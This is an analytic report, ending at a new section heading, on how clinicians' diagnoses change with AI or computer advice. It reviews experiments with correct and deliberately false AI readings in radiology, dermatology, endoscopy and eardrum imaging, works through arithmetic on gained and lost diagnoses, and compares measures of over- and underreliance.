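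But 56% is not a general limit on who should use such programs. The pediatricians and students who tried Isabel began at 67.5% and still improved, because they had no negative consultations. When *h* is zero, the tool does no harm on this measure at any level of skill.

Both *g* and *h* are likely to change as *p* changes. If a group is right more often because its members are more skilled, the cases they still miss are likely to be the hardest, and the program may well fail on those too, which would lower *g*. Skilled clinicians may also be less likely to abandon a right answer, which would lower *h*. In Lau and Coiera's data, clinicians who were very confident before searching kept their answer 83% of the time, compared with 61% for those who were somewhat confident, although the overall relationship with confidence was not quite statistically significant. If a group is right more often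 because the cases are easier, the program will probably be right more often too, so clinicians will lose fewer diagnoses.

What clinicians read also matters. In the search experiment, clinicians who were right at first mostly opened documents associated with wrong answers, while those who were wrong at first mostly opened documents associated with right ones. Both *g* and *h* might have been lower if the two groups had read the same material.

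The formula also gives gained and lost diagnoses equal weight. If a lost diagnosis does *k* times as much harm as a gained one does good, the balance becomes (1 − *p*)*g* − *kph*, and the break-even point falls to *g* / (*g* + *kh*). For Iliad and QMR, a *k* of 2 is enough to cancel the benefit, because the 117 losses would then count as 234, against 232 gains.

It isn't obvious what *k* should be. In the lung-clot case, a doctor who drops the clot from her list might cancel a scan that would have found it. That loss outweighs the gain if the same program helps another doctor recognize bronchitis that would have cleared up anyway. But the program could just as easily lead one doctor to drop bronchitis and another to recognize a clot, and then the gain would matter more. A single value of *k* makes sense only if losses are typically worse than gains, perhaps because people judge a tool more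 harshly for causing an error than for failing to prevent one. Otherwise it would be better to weight each diagnosis by how dangerous it is to miss.

### Separating good advice from bad

Both *g* and *h* depend heavily on how often the advice is right. Suppose that doctors answer 1,000 cases and get 600 right. They accept right advice 60% of the time when their own answer is wrong, and give up a right answer 40% of the time when the advice is wrong. Suppose also, for simplicity, that they never change a right answer after right advice or find the right answer after wrong advice, and that the tool's errors are spread evenly over the cases. The table compares two tools, and all the numbers are invented.

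| | Half the advice is right | 90% of the advice is right |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, advice right | 200 | 360 |
| Corrected (60% of these) | 120 | 216 |
| Doctor right, advice wrong | 300 | 60 |
| Lost (40% of these) | 120 | 24 |
| Net gain | 0 | 192 |
| Final accuracy | 60% | 79% |

The doctors are equally willing to follow bad advice in both columns, but their losses cancel their gains with the first tool, while their accuracy rises by 19 points with the second. An experiment in which researchers make half the advice wrong can therefore be useful for measuring how often doctors follow errors without being a good test of whether a real tool would help. In the trial in Pakistan described earlier, one group had planted errors in three of its six vignettes, which is close to the first column.

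A real tool's errors wouldn't be spread evenly. Suppose all 100 errors of the better tool fell on cases that the doctors had also got wrong. The tool would then be right on every case the doctors had got right, so they would lose no correct diagnoses. But it could correct only 300 of their 400 wrong answers, and they would accept 180 of those corrections. The net gain would fall slightly, from 192 to 180.

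Doctors may also check a good tool less carefully. Goddard cites studies, mostly from aviation, in which people became complacent when automation was highly but not perfectly reliable. Even so, an accurate tool can help overall. If doctors abandoned 80% of their right answers when the better tool was wrong, instead of 40%, they would lose 48 diagnoses but still have a net gain of 168. The studies in Goddard's review rarely stated how often the system was right, so this calculation is often impossible.

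To estimate the effect of bad advice alone, Goddard pooled four other studies, each with a comparison group that had no computer advice. Three were about reading electrocardiograms, and in the fourth, nurses checked orders for children's drug infusions. People who received wrong advice made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 opportunities (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for people without advice. The pooled risk was 1.26 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), which is the source of the common claim that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. That is a relative increase. The absolute increase was about 12 percentage points, so it would be misleading to blame the computer for all the errors made by people who received wrong advice.

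### The eight patterns

In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) use a three-digit code for the clinician's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer, in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For example, 011 means the clinician was wrong at first, saw right advice and ended up right. The table applies the code to the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, using counts calculated from its published totals.

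| Pattern | First answer | Advice | Final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | 110 |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 61 |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 17 |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | 31 |
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | 467 |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 44 |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 |

A diagnosis counts as lost in Friedman's negative consultations whatever the program suggested, so they include both 100 and 110, which would be 23 decisions here. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, follows Goddard in using negative consultations but defines them more narrowly, as correct judgments overridden by wrong system output. By that definition, there were 17.

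Cabitza and colleagues call pattern 100 misuse, which is overreliance where the clinician would have been right to keep the first diagnosis. They call pattern 010 disuse, which is underreliance where the clinician would have been right to switch to the AI's answer. Deference is the share of disagreements in which the clinician switches to the AI's answer, whether or not the AI is right. In the dermatology experiment, physicians deferred in 127 (58%) of the 219 decisions where only one side was right. Deference is neither good nor bad in itself, since 110 of those switches corrected a wrong diagnosis and the other 17 replaced a right one.

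Appropriate reliance is meant to be the overall score for using advice well. It includes every case in which the clinician accepts the AI's correction of a wrong answer (011), keeps a right answer despite wrong advice (101), or finds the right answer when both the first answer and the advice were wrong (001). Cabitza and colleagues divide by all cases, including those in which the clinician and the AI agreed from the start. They count a case that was right throughout (111) only if the clinician became more confident, and one that was wrong throughout (000) only if the clinician became less confident.

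This rule can change the score a lot even when the physicians' answers stay the same. In the dermatology experiment, appropriate reliance would have been 141 out of 736, or 19%, if nobody's confidence had moved, and 89% if confidence had moved the right way every time. Cabitza and colleagues class the first score as "insufficient" and the second as "excellent".

The rule has a reasonable basis, because a clinician who grows surer of a wrong diagnosis may stop looking for the right one. But a doctor who correctly diagnoses a simple fracture, is already certain, and sees the AI agree also lowers the score. On the six-point confidence scale that Cabitza and colleagues used, anyone who starts at six cannot become more confident. Their pooled score was only 28%, in studies where the AI contradicted the first answer in just 27% of cases. The other cases could count toward the score only if the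 clinician's confidence changed or, rarely, if the clinician abandoned a wrong answer that the AI shared.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) takes the opposite approach and leaves out cases where the first answer and the advice agree, on the grounds that nobody can infer reliance from them. Its four categories are the first four rows of the table, and it calls 101 "correct self-reliance". With only those rows, the dermatology experiment's score would be 141 out of 219, or 64%. This seems a better summary of how physicians handled disagreement, and confidence can be measured separately.

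*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) lists three competing sets of names for the eight patterns. The measures also differ, as some researchers report proportions while Cabitza's group has used odds ratios. Cabitza and colleagues measure automation bias as the logarithm of the ratio between the odds of abandoning a right answer after wrong advice (100) and the odds of keeping it (101). Zero means clinicians do both equally often, and a negative value means they keep the right answer more often.

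The dermatology experiment would score about −0.6. A negative value means only that clinicians resisted more than half the time. The physicians in this experiment still gave in over a third of the time, which a hospital would be unlikely to consider negligible. Cabitza and colleagues, however, interpreted the clearly negative values in their own studies as showing negligible automation bias.

All of these measures also miss some harmful changes, because they record only whether an answer is right. Suppose a doctor thinks the woman with the lung clot has pneumonia, and the program wrongly suggests heart failure. The pattern is 000 whether or not he switches, because both diagnoses are wrong, but switching may change the treatment he gives her.

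## What do image readers do when the AI is made to give a false reading?

Image readers make many more mistakes when researchers make the AI give a false reading, and in most of these experiments experienced readers do too. The effect ranges from a loss of about six percentage points in an experiment on skin lesions to a gap of 60 points in one on mammograms. It varies partly because researchers use different comparisons, such as readers' results with correct AI readings of other images or the same readers' results without AI.

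### Building a fake AI

Researchers need images with a well-established answer, and they have to write the AI's output themselves. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, used 90 chest X-rays. Half showed a biopsy-confirmed lung cancer, and half came from patients whose CT scan within two weeks of the X-ray showed no nodule or mass. Atalay, a chest radiologist, chose what a nonexistent AI would report for each one. The results were correct for 78 X-rays, but wrongly labeled four of the cancers "normal" and eight of the cancer-free X-rays "abnormal".

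The readers also have to find the AI credible. Bernstein and colleagues told six radiologists that they were helping to evaluate several AI programs, each of which scored above 0.85 on a standard accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The invented results did score that high. One of the six still suspected that the experimenter was really studying the radiologists, and the researchers excluded that person from the analysis.

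Experimenters can also win readers' trust by letting them see the AI being right. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by showing the run of ten correct suggestions mentioned earlier before any of the 12 wrong ones. The display also helped. Pictures in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show software that appears to load each mammogram, evaluate it and produce a heat map.

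### Right suggestions against wrong ones

Radiologists in the mammogram experiment gave each image a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 point to cancer. The category largely determines whether a woman goes home, comes back for another scan or has a biopsy, though it isn't a diagnosis. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists categorized correctly. The years of experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

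| Readers | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, an inexperienced radiologist typically got two or three right, and a very experienced one got five or six.

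The two columns describe different mammograms, and the results include no readings without AI. RSNA and Sánchez both write that accuracy "fell" from about 80% to 20%, but this doesn't mean that radiologists abandoned correct answers on three mammograms in five. Right suggestions presumably raised accuracy in the first column, and wrong ones lowered it in the second. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% correctly on their own, for example, right suggestions would account for 20 points of the gap and wrong ones for 40. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the others. Still, the wrong suggestions almost certainly did a lot of damage, because it is difficult to believe that practicing radiologists working alone would put only a fifth of mammograms in the correct category.

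The direction of the error mattered. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely to follow it than the other two groups, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 and 1.2. In a clinic, such mistakes would lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies rather than missed cancers. Reading times also got shorter during the experiment, perhaps because the radiologists were checking less or had just got used to the software.

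Researchers can deal with the problem of harder images by testing every case with both a sensible and a false AI reading. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) made two versions of a survey with the same 15 breast cases. Each case had a sensible cancer risk estimate in one version and a misleading estimate, at least 33 percentage points away, in the other. Twenty radiology residents each completed one version, so nobody saw a case twice. They read written descriptions rather than scans. ChatGPT wrote the cases, and two radiologists edited them and agreed on the answers.

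The ten residents in their first three years of training recommended the correct next step, such as a biopsy, in 58 of 75 answers when the estimate was sensible and 34 of 75 when it was misleading. The ten in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, were correct in 68 of 75 answers with sensible estimates and 67 of 75 with misleading ones. The junior residents' correct answers for cancers fell from 23 of 25 to 12 of 25 when the AI rated the cancers low-risk.

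False AI output misled the senior residents much less than it misled the radiologists with 15 years' experience in the mammogram experiment. The senior residents seem to have noticed the errors. On a scale of 1 to 5, their median confidence in the misleading estimates was 1, compared with 3 for junior residents. The errors were probably easier to notice in written cases, because the description already names the worrying features and a resident who knows the rules can check the estimate against them. A radiologist looking at a mammogram has to find the features first. The AI was also wrong half the time, which might have made the senior residents more suspicious of it.

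Neither experiment shows how the readers would have done with no AI at all.

### The same images without AI

Bernstein and colleagues had their radiologists read the same 90 X-rays four times, with at least a month between sessions. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists saw the invented results and heard the experimenter read each one aloud. For each X-ray, they decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

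The researchers also varied what they said would happen to the AI's results. In one session, they told the radiologists that the results would be saved in the patient's file, and in another that the results would be deleted. In the last session, they said the results would be saved, and the program drew a box around anything it classified as abnormal. The table shows the percentage of wrong decisions by the five remaining radiologists on the X-rays where the AI was wrong.

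| | No AI | Saved, no box | Deleted, no box | Saved, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI called normal | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Cancer-free X-rays the AI called abnormal | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

The same radiologists read the same X-rays throughout, so this is much better evidence of harm than comparing right and wrong suggestions. Radiologists working alone hardly ever missed the four cancers, but with false reassurance they missed between a fifth and a third. The cancer-free X-rays evidently looked suspicious to begin with, since radiologists asked for a CT unprompted about half the time.

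The finding about the patient's file has attracted interest because it would be easy to act on. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI when the disagreement is on record, perhaps because agreeing seems safer if a lawyer looks at the file. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Five radiologists reading eight X-rays make 40 decisions, so the difference between 86.0% and 80.5% is about two decisions. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference in missed cancers was not. However, nobody in the experiment could be sued, so a real record might have a stronger effect.

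The program drew a box only when it called an X-ray abnormal, so the four cancers it called normal looked the same whether or not boxes were turned on. Yet the radiologists missed fewer of these cancers in the session with boxes. Bernstein and colleagues think the boxes may have saved effort on other X-rays and left more attention for these. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same 90 X-rays for the fourth time, so practice could explain the improvement just as well.

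False alarms from AI had a similar effect on readers of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the number of readings in which inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable fell from 19 of 30 without AI to seven of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

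### Starting from the reader's own answer

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) altered the output of a real AI. Their neural network gives an image of a pigmented skin lesion a probability for each of seven categories, including melanoma and ordinary moles. In a game-like online experiment, 155 people with under a year to more than ten years of experience diagnosed each image alone, then saw the probabilities and answered again. For two of the 17 images in each batch, the researchers rearranged the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest one.

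The median participant gained 9.5 percentage points in accuracy with the network's genuine output, but lost 6.3 points compared with their own first answers when the output was altered. In a blog post about the experiment, *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler say that both novices and experts could do worse with the faulty AI than with none, which they call "a bit scary".

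A loss of 6.3 points is much smaller than the figures for mammograms. Even the gap between the two results, which is closer to what Dratsch and colleagues measured, is only about 16 points. One likely reason is that the participants had already committed to an answer. They also saw a probability for every category, so they could tell whether the network assigned their own diagnosis any real probability.

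These probabilities seem to have mattered a lot. In a larger experiment on the same website, Tschandl and colleagues found that people changed their diagnosis more often when the network gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs. People who kept their own diagnosis when it differed from the network's top one had typically chosen the diagnosis it ranked second or third.

Rearranging a network's probabilities makes its false readings unusually persuasive. If the network gave melanoma a 90% probability and the researchers swap that figure with the one for a mole, the output now shows a 90% probability of a mole, and melanoma may be near the bottom. When a real network makes a mistake, its top probability is probably lower on average, and the right diagnosis may well be in second place. But Tschandl and colleagues were trying to imitate worse failures than everyday mistakes,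 such as those of a network given images unlike the ones it was trained on, or one that somebody has tampered with.

### When no mark seems to mean no cancer

Researchers studied this problem in mammography long before neural networks became dominant. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied the errors of a real product, R2 ImageChecker, which marks suspicious areas on mammograms, in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output*. A large British trial had found that the marks made no significant difference to readers' overall accuracy. But only about 16 of the trial's 180 cases were cancers that the program had missed, too few to show how readers respond to a miss.

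Alberdi and colleagues therefore put together a new set of 30 cancers and 30 normal cases from the manufacturer's collection. The program had missed 20 of the cancers, leaving nine unmarked and marking the wrong place on the other 11. These were the program's real errors, but the researchers chose how many of them the readers would see, much as later researchers did with planted errors.

Twenty readers who knew the program from the trial reviewed the set with its marks. They caught so few of the cancers that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to review the same cases without the program. For the nine unmarked cancers, readers with the program correctly called the woman back for more tests 21% of the time, compared with 46% for those without it. For the 11 cancers with marks in the wrong place, the figures were 53% and 66%. Excluding six cancers that were probably invisible on the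 films, the figures for unmarked cancers were 33% and 54%.

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the groups may have differed in how readily they called women back. Readers without the program also caught more of the ten cancers that it had marked correctly (90% versus 81%) and called back more healthy women (14% versus 10%), though neither difference was statistically significant. Greater caution among these readers might explain part of their 25-point advantage on the unmarked cancers, but probably not all of it.

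Alberdi and colleagues considered two explanations. Readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed something ambiguous and taken the absence of a mark as a sign that it was harmless. The program was meant to point out areas, not to judge them, so the second use was never intended. A more recent eye-tracking experiment offered some support for the first explanation. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked slightly less at cancers a commercial AI had missed than when they read the same cases without it.

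Either habit could be sensible in ordinary use. In each of the British trial's sets of 60 cases, one or two of the unmarked cases were cancers and six to 11 were normal. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Readers who had learned that an unmarked mammogram is usually normal were applying a reasonable rule to a set in which it worked much less well. Some seem not to have noticed the difference. Of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

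### From susceptibility to harm

Sánchez argues that the mammogram experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but doesn't show how large the effect would be in routine screening. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement from five radiology societies, also describes the result as coming from "an experimental setting". This caution seems right, mainly because the harm depends on how often the AI is wrong. If we assume, generously, that the whole 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists came from wrong suggestions doing harm, the AI would cause 18 wrong readings in every 100 at the experiment's 30% error rate, and three in every 100 if a real tool were wrong on 5% of mammograms.

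This objection applies less to Bernstein and colleagues, whose fake AI was about as accurate as real ones. It missed four of 45 cancers, or about nine in 100. If radiologists wrongly dismissed an extra 30% of those nine, as they did when the results were to be saved, the AI would cause about three more missed cancers per 100. When the AI was right, the radiologists did better than they had alone, and its correct results on the other 91 cancers could easily make up for the three missed. But the radiologists might have caught most of those 91 without it.

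Clinicians may also become more susceptible to a tool's errors as it improves, because of the complacency that Goddard described. Jackson and colleagues found some evidence that clinicians react to errors. Wrong AI advice lowered their trust in one study and their confidence in their own decisions in two others.

Bernstein and colleagues think their experiment understates the danger of false AI readings because they placed the errors on X-rays that they expected radiologists to read correctly. They suppose that radiologists would be easier to mislead on harder X-rays. That may be true of each decision, but radiologists would also make more mistakes on harder X-rays without AI, so there would be fewer correct readings for the AI to change. It isn't clear which effect matters more.

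Using a simulated AI also raises the question of whether the readers were responding to a machine at all. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. If that holds for image reading, a false report from a respected colleague might mislead a radiologist about as badly as a false heat map.

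Finally, readers in most of these experiments could hardly avoid the AI's opinion. Bernstein's radiologists had it read out to them 90 times a session. In the Pakistani trial of GPT-4o, doctors had to choose to open the advice, and not all of them did. Most of the experiments therefore resemble a hospital where software marks every scan automatically more than one where radiologists have to open a separate window, which they may often not bother to do.

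## When image advice is mostly right, how many correct diagnoses are lost?

When image advice is mostly right, clinicians lose roughly three to eight correct diagnoses in every 100 cases and gain two to eight times as many. These figures come from three recent experiments in which clinicians diagnosed the same images or videos with and without an AI that was right at least 85% of the time. Wrong advice explains only some of the losses, because clinicians also dropped correct diagnoses that matched the AI's advice.

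### Losing a diagnosis that the AI supports

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, gave 100 photographs of eardrums to three otology professors and ten residents, who classified each one as showing a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later, they diagnosed the same images in a new order with the answers of an AI that was right on 95 of them.

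Of the 1,300 pairs of answers, 384 went from wrong to right and 46 from right to wrong, and accuracy rose from 64% to 90%. In 33 of the 46 losses, the clinician's first answer had matched the AI's, so the clinician had moved away from a correct suggestion. Only the other 13 could be automation bias, so counting all 46 would overstate it more than threefold.

Yi and colleagues attribute the 33 losses to clinicians' inconsistency over three months. That is easy to believe, because the clinicians spent a median of three seconds on each image. Inconsistency probably also caused some of the other 13 losses and some of the gains, since a clinician who is unsure whether there is fluid behind an eardrum may guess better the second time. The residents may also have learned something in three months. But neither inconsistency nor learning is likely to explain most of a gain this large.

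Clinicians gave up a correct first diagnosis after wrong advice only 13 times because the AI was rarely wrong. The published counts imply that it contradicted a correct first diagnosis between 41 and 46 times, so clinicians gave up about three in ten of those diagnoses.

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, found a similar mixture of losses. Twenty-two endoscopists watched videos of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and judged whether any tissue was cancerous or precancerous. The AI marked suspicious areas with a heat map. Across 1,034 pairs of answers, the endoscopists gained 91 correct diagnoses and lost 31. The AI had been right in 11 of those 31 cases.

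Roser and colleagues attribute those 11 to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to trust an algorithm. That could explain keeping a wrong answer, but it would be an odd reason to abandon a right answer that the algorithm supports, so inconsistency seems more likely here too.

They also write in their abstract that 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect. In their table, the 9% is those 11 losses as a share of the 122 answers that changed between right and wrong. The endoscopists started with 710 correct diagnoses and lost 31 of them, or 4%.

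In the largest of the three experiments, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students viewed 21 eardrum images, then immediately viewed them again with invented AI results, three of which were wrong. The table compares the three experiments. The range in its first row is calculated from published totals.

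| Experiment | Pairs of answers | AI right | Gained | Lost after wrong advice | Lost although the AI was right | Still wrong despite right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | 1,300 | 95% | 384 | 13 | 33 | 64–69 |
| Roser and colleagues | 1,034 | 85% | 91 | 20 | 11 | 154 |
| Hedman and colleagues | 5,439 | 86% | 828 | 174 | 284 | 746 |

The Swedish counts imply that accuracy rose from 64% to 70%, but Hedman and colleagues report a rise to 75%. The mismatch comes entirely from images on which the AI was right, so the last two figures in the Swedish row may add up to about 240 too many. The 174 correct diagnoses lost after wrong advice are consistent with the reported accuracy.

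How often clinicians drop a correct diagnosis that the AI supports seems to depend partly on the experiment's design. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians reconsidered a diagnosis they had just given, and they dropped 6 of the 473 correct ones that the AI agreed with (about 1%). In the two eardrum experiments, clinicians diagnosed every image again from scratch, and they dropped about 4% of the correct diagnoses that the AI agreed with in the Korean experiment and up to 9% in the Swedish one.

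### Ignoring right advice

In all three experiments, far more clinicians stayed wrong despite correct advice than gave up a right answer after wrong advice. The endoscopists watching the Barrett's videos disregarded correct advice and ended up wrong in 165 cases, or 16% of the total. In 154 of these, they had been wrong from the start. They corrected only 86 of the 240 wrong first answers for which the AI's advice was correct. When the researchers asked why they had disregarded the AI, the endoscopists often gave no specific reason except that it "did not feel right".

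If the endoscopists had accepted the AI's answer every time, they would have been right in 85% of cases instead of 74%, a gain of about 11 percentage points. Roser and colleagues suggest that blind trust would have corrected around 16% more cases, but that figure leaves out the 55 cases in which the endoscopists ended up right and the AI was wrong.

Cabitza and colleagues found the same reluctance when they pooled six of their own studies, which included more than 300 clinicians. The clinicians read knee MRIs, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy video, and gave an answer before and after seeing the AI's. The AI was right about 80% of the time in the five studies for which the researchers state its accuracy. Clinicians kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with the AI, and the researchers conclude that underreliance is more common and more consequential than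 overreliance.

The paper gives different pooled figures in different places, so its exact results are uncertain. The average gain in accuracy is 2 percentage points in the abstract and 3.5 in the main text. The automation bias score is −1.83 in the text and −1.50 in the table. Self-anchoring bias, the corresponding score for keeping an incorrect answer after correct advice, is 0.56 in the text and 0.70 in the table.

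Both sets of scores imply that clinicians gave up roughly one in six of their correct diagnoses after wrong advice, and kept roughly two in three of their incorrect diagnoses after correct advice.

The six studies varied widely around the average. The radiologists reading knee scans switched to the AI's answer in only 13% of disagreements, and their accuracy rose by 1 point. The orthopedic specialists reading spinal X-rays switched in 44%, and their accuracy rose by 9 points, but only seven specialists took part and each read just 12 images. The AI for the spinal X-rays was less accurate than the average specialist, but it could still help because it was right about some of the cases that the specialists got wrong.

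In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues reanalyzed ten datasets and also found that people mostly stick to their own answers. People accepted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong. Only four of the datasets are medical, covering skin lesions and colonoscopy, and the others include tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, so these rates may not be typical of clinicians.

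Underreliance isn't universal, either. In the Korean experiment, clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 79% of disagreements. The AI's 95% accuracy presumably helped, and clinicians may have felt little need to defend first answers they had given three months earlier. Without the AI, the professors had been well ahead of the senior residents. They accepted its answer less often (66% of disagreements, compared with 84%), and with its help they were right in 90% of cases, compared with 94% for the senior residents.

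Clinicians may reject correct advice partly because they are confident in their own diagnosis. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents changed their classification of a mammogram after seeing AI output in only 3.6% of the readings they were most sure of, compared with 23% to 27% of those in the two lowest confidence groups. This makes sense if residents are usually right when they feel sure, but it also makes their confident mistakes hard to correct.

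### Can clinicians tell good advice from bad?

Clinicians can tell good advice from bad to some extent. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, showed 21 endoscopists 504 video clips of growths in the bowel, first without a real AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. The AI's advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48 when it was right and divided them by 1.85 when it was wrong. The endoscopists considered both their own confidence and how reliable the AI seemed on each case, and with its help they did better than either they or the AI had done alone.

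*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested a much worse AI. It had done well on laboratory test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the experiment, which were X-rays of hands, arms and elbows from a hospital in Australia. Fifty-four student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each looked at three examinations, then saw the AI's heat maps and diagnosis. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

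| Readers | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All | +13.4 | −4.8 |
| Students | +13.0 | −9.6 |
| Qualified radiographers | +14.7 | −4.3 |

Right advice helped students about as much as it helped radiographers, but wrong advice harmed students' performance more than twice as much as radiographers'. Overall, the AI still helped both groups.

These figures seem too favorable. If they held for any advice, advice chosen by coin toss between "normal" and "abnormal" would raise accuracy by about four points. Some of the improvement probably came from looking again, since participants first saw the images in each examination one at a time and later saw them all together. This would make correct advice look more helpful than it was and hide some of the harm from wrong advice. Many participants also used their phones, which are not ideal for finding a small fracture.

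Experience did not protect doctors from being misled in the Swedish experiment. On the three images with wrong suggestions, the most experienced doctors' accuracy fell from 56% to 36%, slightly more than the medical students' accuracy, which fell from 35% to 17%. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless write that incorrect suggestions did not mislead the most experienced doctors.

### Why both wrong advice and ignored advice can matter

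Some researchers read results like these as a warning about wrong advice, and others as evidence that clinicians ignore too much right advice. Both readings can be true of the same clinicians. Suppose clinicians' first diagnoses are right in 700 of 1,000 cases, and that when the AI disagrees, they accept right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time, as people did in the data Berger and colleagues analyzed. For simplicity, suppose also that the AI's errors are spread evenly over the cases and that clinicians never change a diagnosis the AI agrees with.

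| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 70% of the time | AI right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 92 | 71 | 51 |
| Still wrong despite right advice | 178 | 139 | 99 |
| Right answers lost | 14 | 42 | 70 |
| Net gain | +78 | +29 | −19 |

Clinicians using the best AI ignore 178 useful corrections and lose only 14 correct diagnoses, so a researcher would worry about underreliance. But they lose more correct diagnoses than they gain when they use the worst AI.

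It also matters whether the AI and the clinicians get the same cases wrong. The next table shows how often clinicians were right without AI, for cases the AI got right and for cases it got wrong.

| Experiment | Unaided accuracy where the AI was right | Unaided accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Roser and colleagues | 73% | 45% |
| Hedman and colleagues | 67% | 41% |
| Yi and colleagues | 64% | 63–71% |
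| Rainey and colleagues | 49% | 62% |

In the first two experiments, the AI tended to fail on cases that clinicians also found hard. As in the earlier invented example, this overlap reduces both losses and corrections. If the AI's errors on the Barrett's videos had been spread evenly, and the endoscopists had been just as willing to change their minds, they would have lost about 30 correct diagnoses to wrong advice instead of 20, and right advice would have helped them correct about 99 diagnoses instead of 86. The net gain would have been nearly the same, but the AI would have looked more dangerous because more correct diagnoses were lost.

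People may be easier to mislead on hard cases. On the three Swedish images with wrong advice, participants abandoned 174 of their 322 right answers (54%), compared with 29% for the endoscopists. Hedman and colleagues point out that those images were difficult, which may have made the AI's mistakes harder to notice.

In Rainey and colleagues' experiment, the AI failed on examinations that readers found easier than the rest. Such an AI can help because it is right about some of the cases that people miss, but its errors can also lead readers to abandon more correct diagnoses.

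Doctors seem to leave more errors uncorrected by ignoring correct advice than they make by following wrong advice, at least when the AI is right 80% of the time or more. Even so, a hospital might reasonably be much more willing to tolerate a tool that doctors often ignore than one that causes a missed cancer.

Telling clinicians to trust AI more would also be a risky response. Accepting every AI answer would have raised accuracy from 90% to 95% in the Korean experiment, but lowered it from about 61% to 57% with the AI that Rainey and colleagues tested. A hospital would have had little warning of this from that AI's good laboratory results, so it makes sense to check a tool's accuracy on local patients before encouraging anyone to follow it.

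Berger and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by hiding the AI's answer from the clinician. If the clinician and the AI independently agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second clinician decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. In simulations on ten existing datasets, this method was more accurate in every one than showing clinicians the AI's advice. The gain was about one to five percentage points in the four medical datasets, where 20% to 35% of cases would have needed a second clinician.

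This approach makes better use of the AI's right answers but is worse at rejecting its wrong ones. Across all ten sets, when the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person chose the right answer only 47% of the time, while people who saw wrong advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time. The same case can also mislead both people and the AI.

### When the reference diagnosis is in doubt

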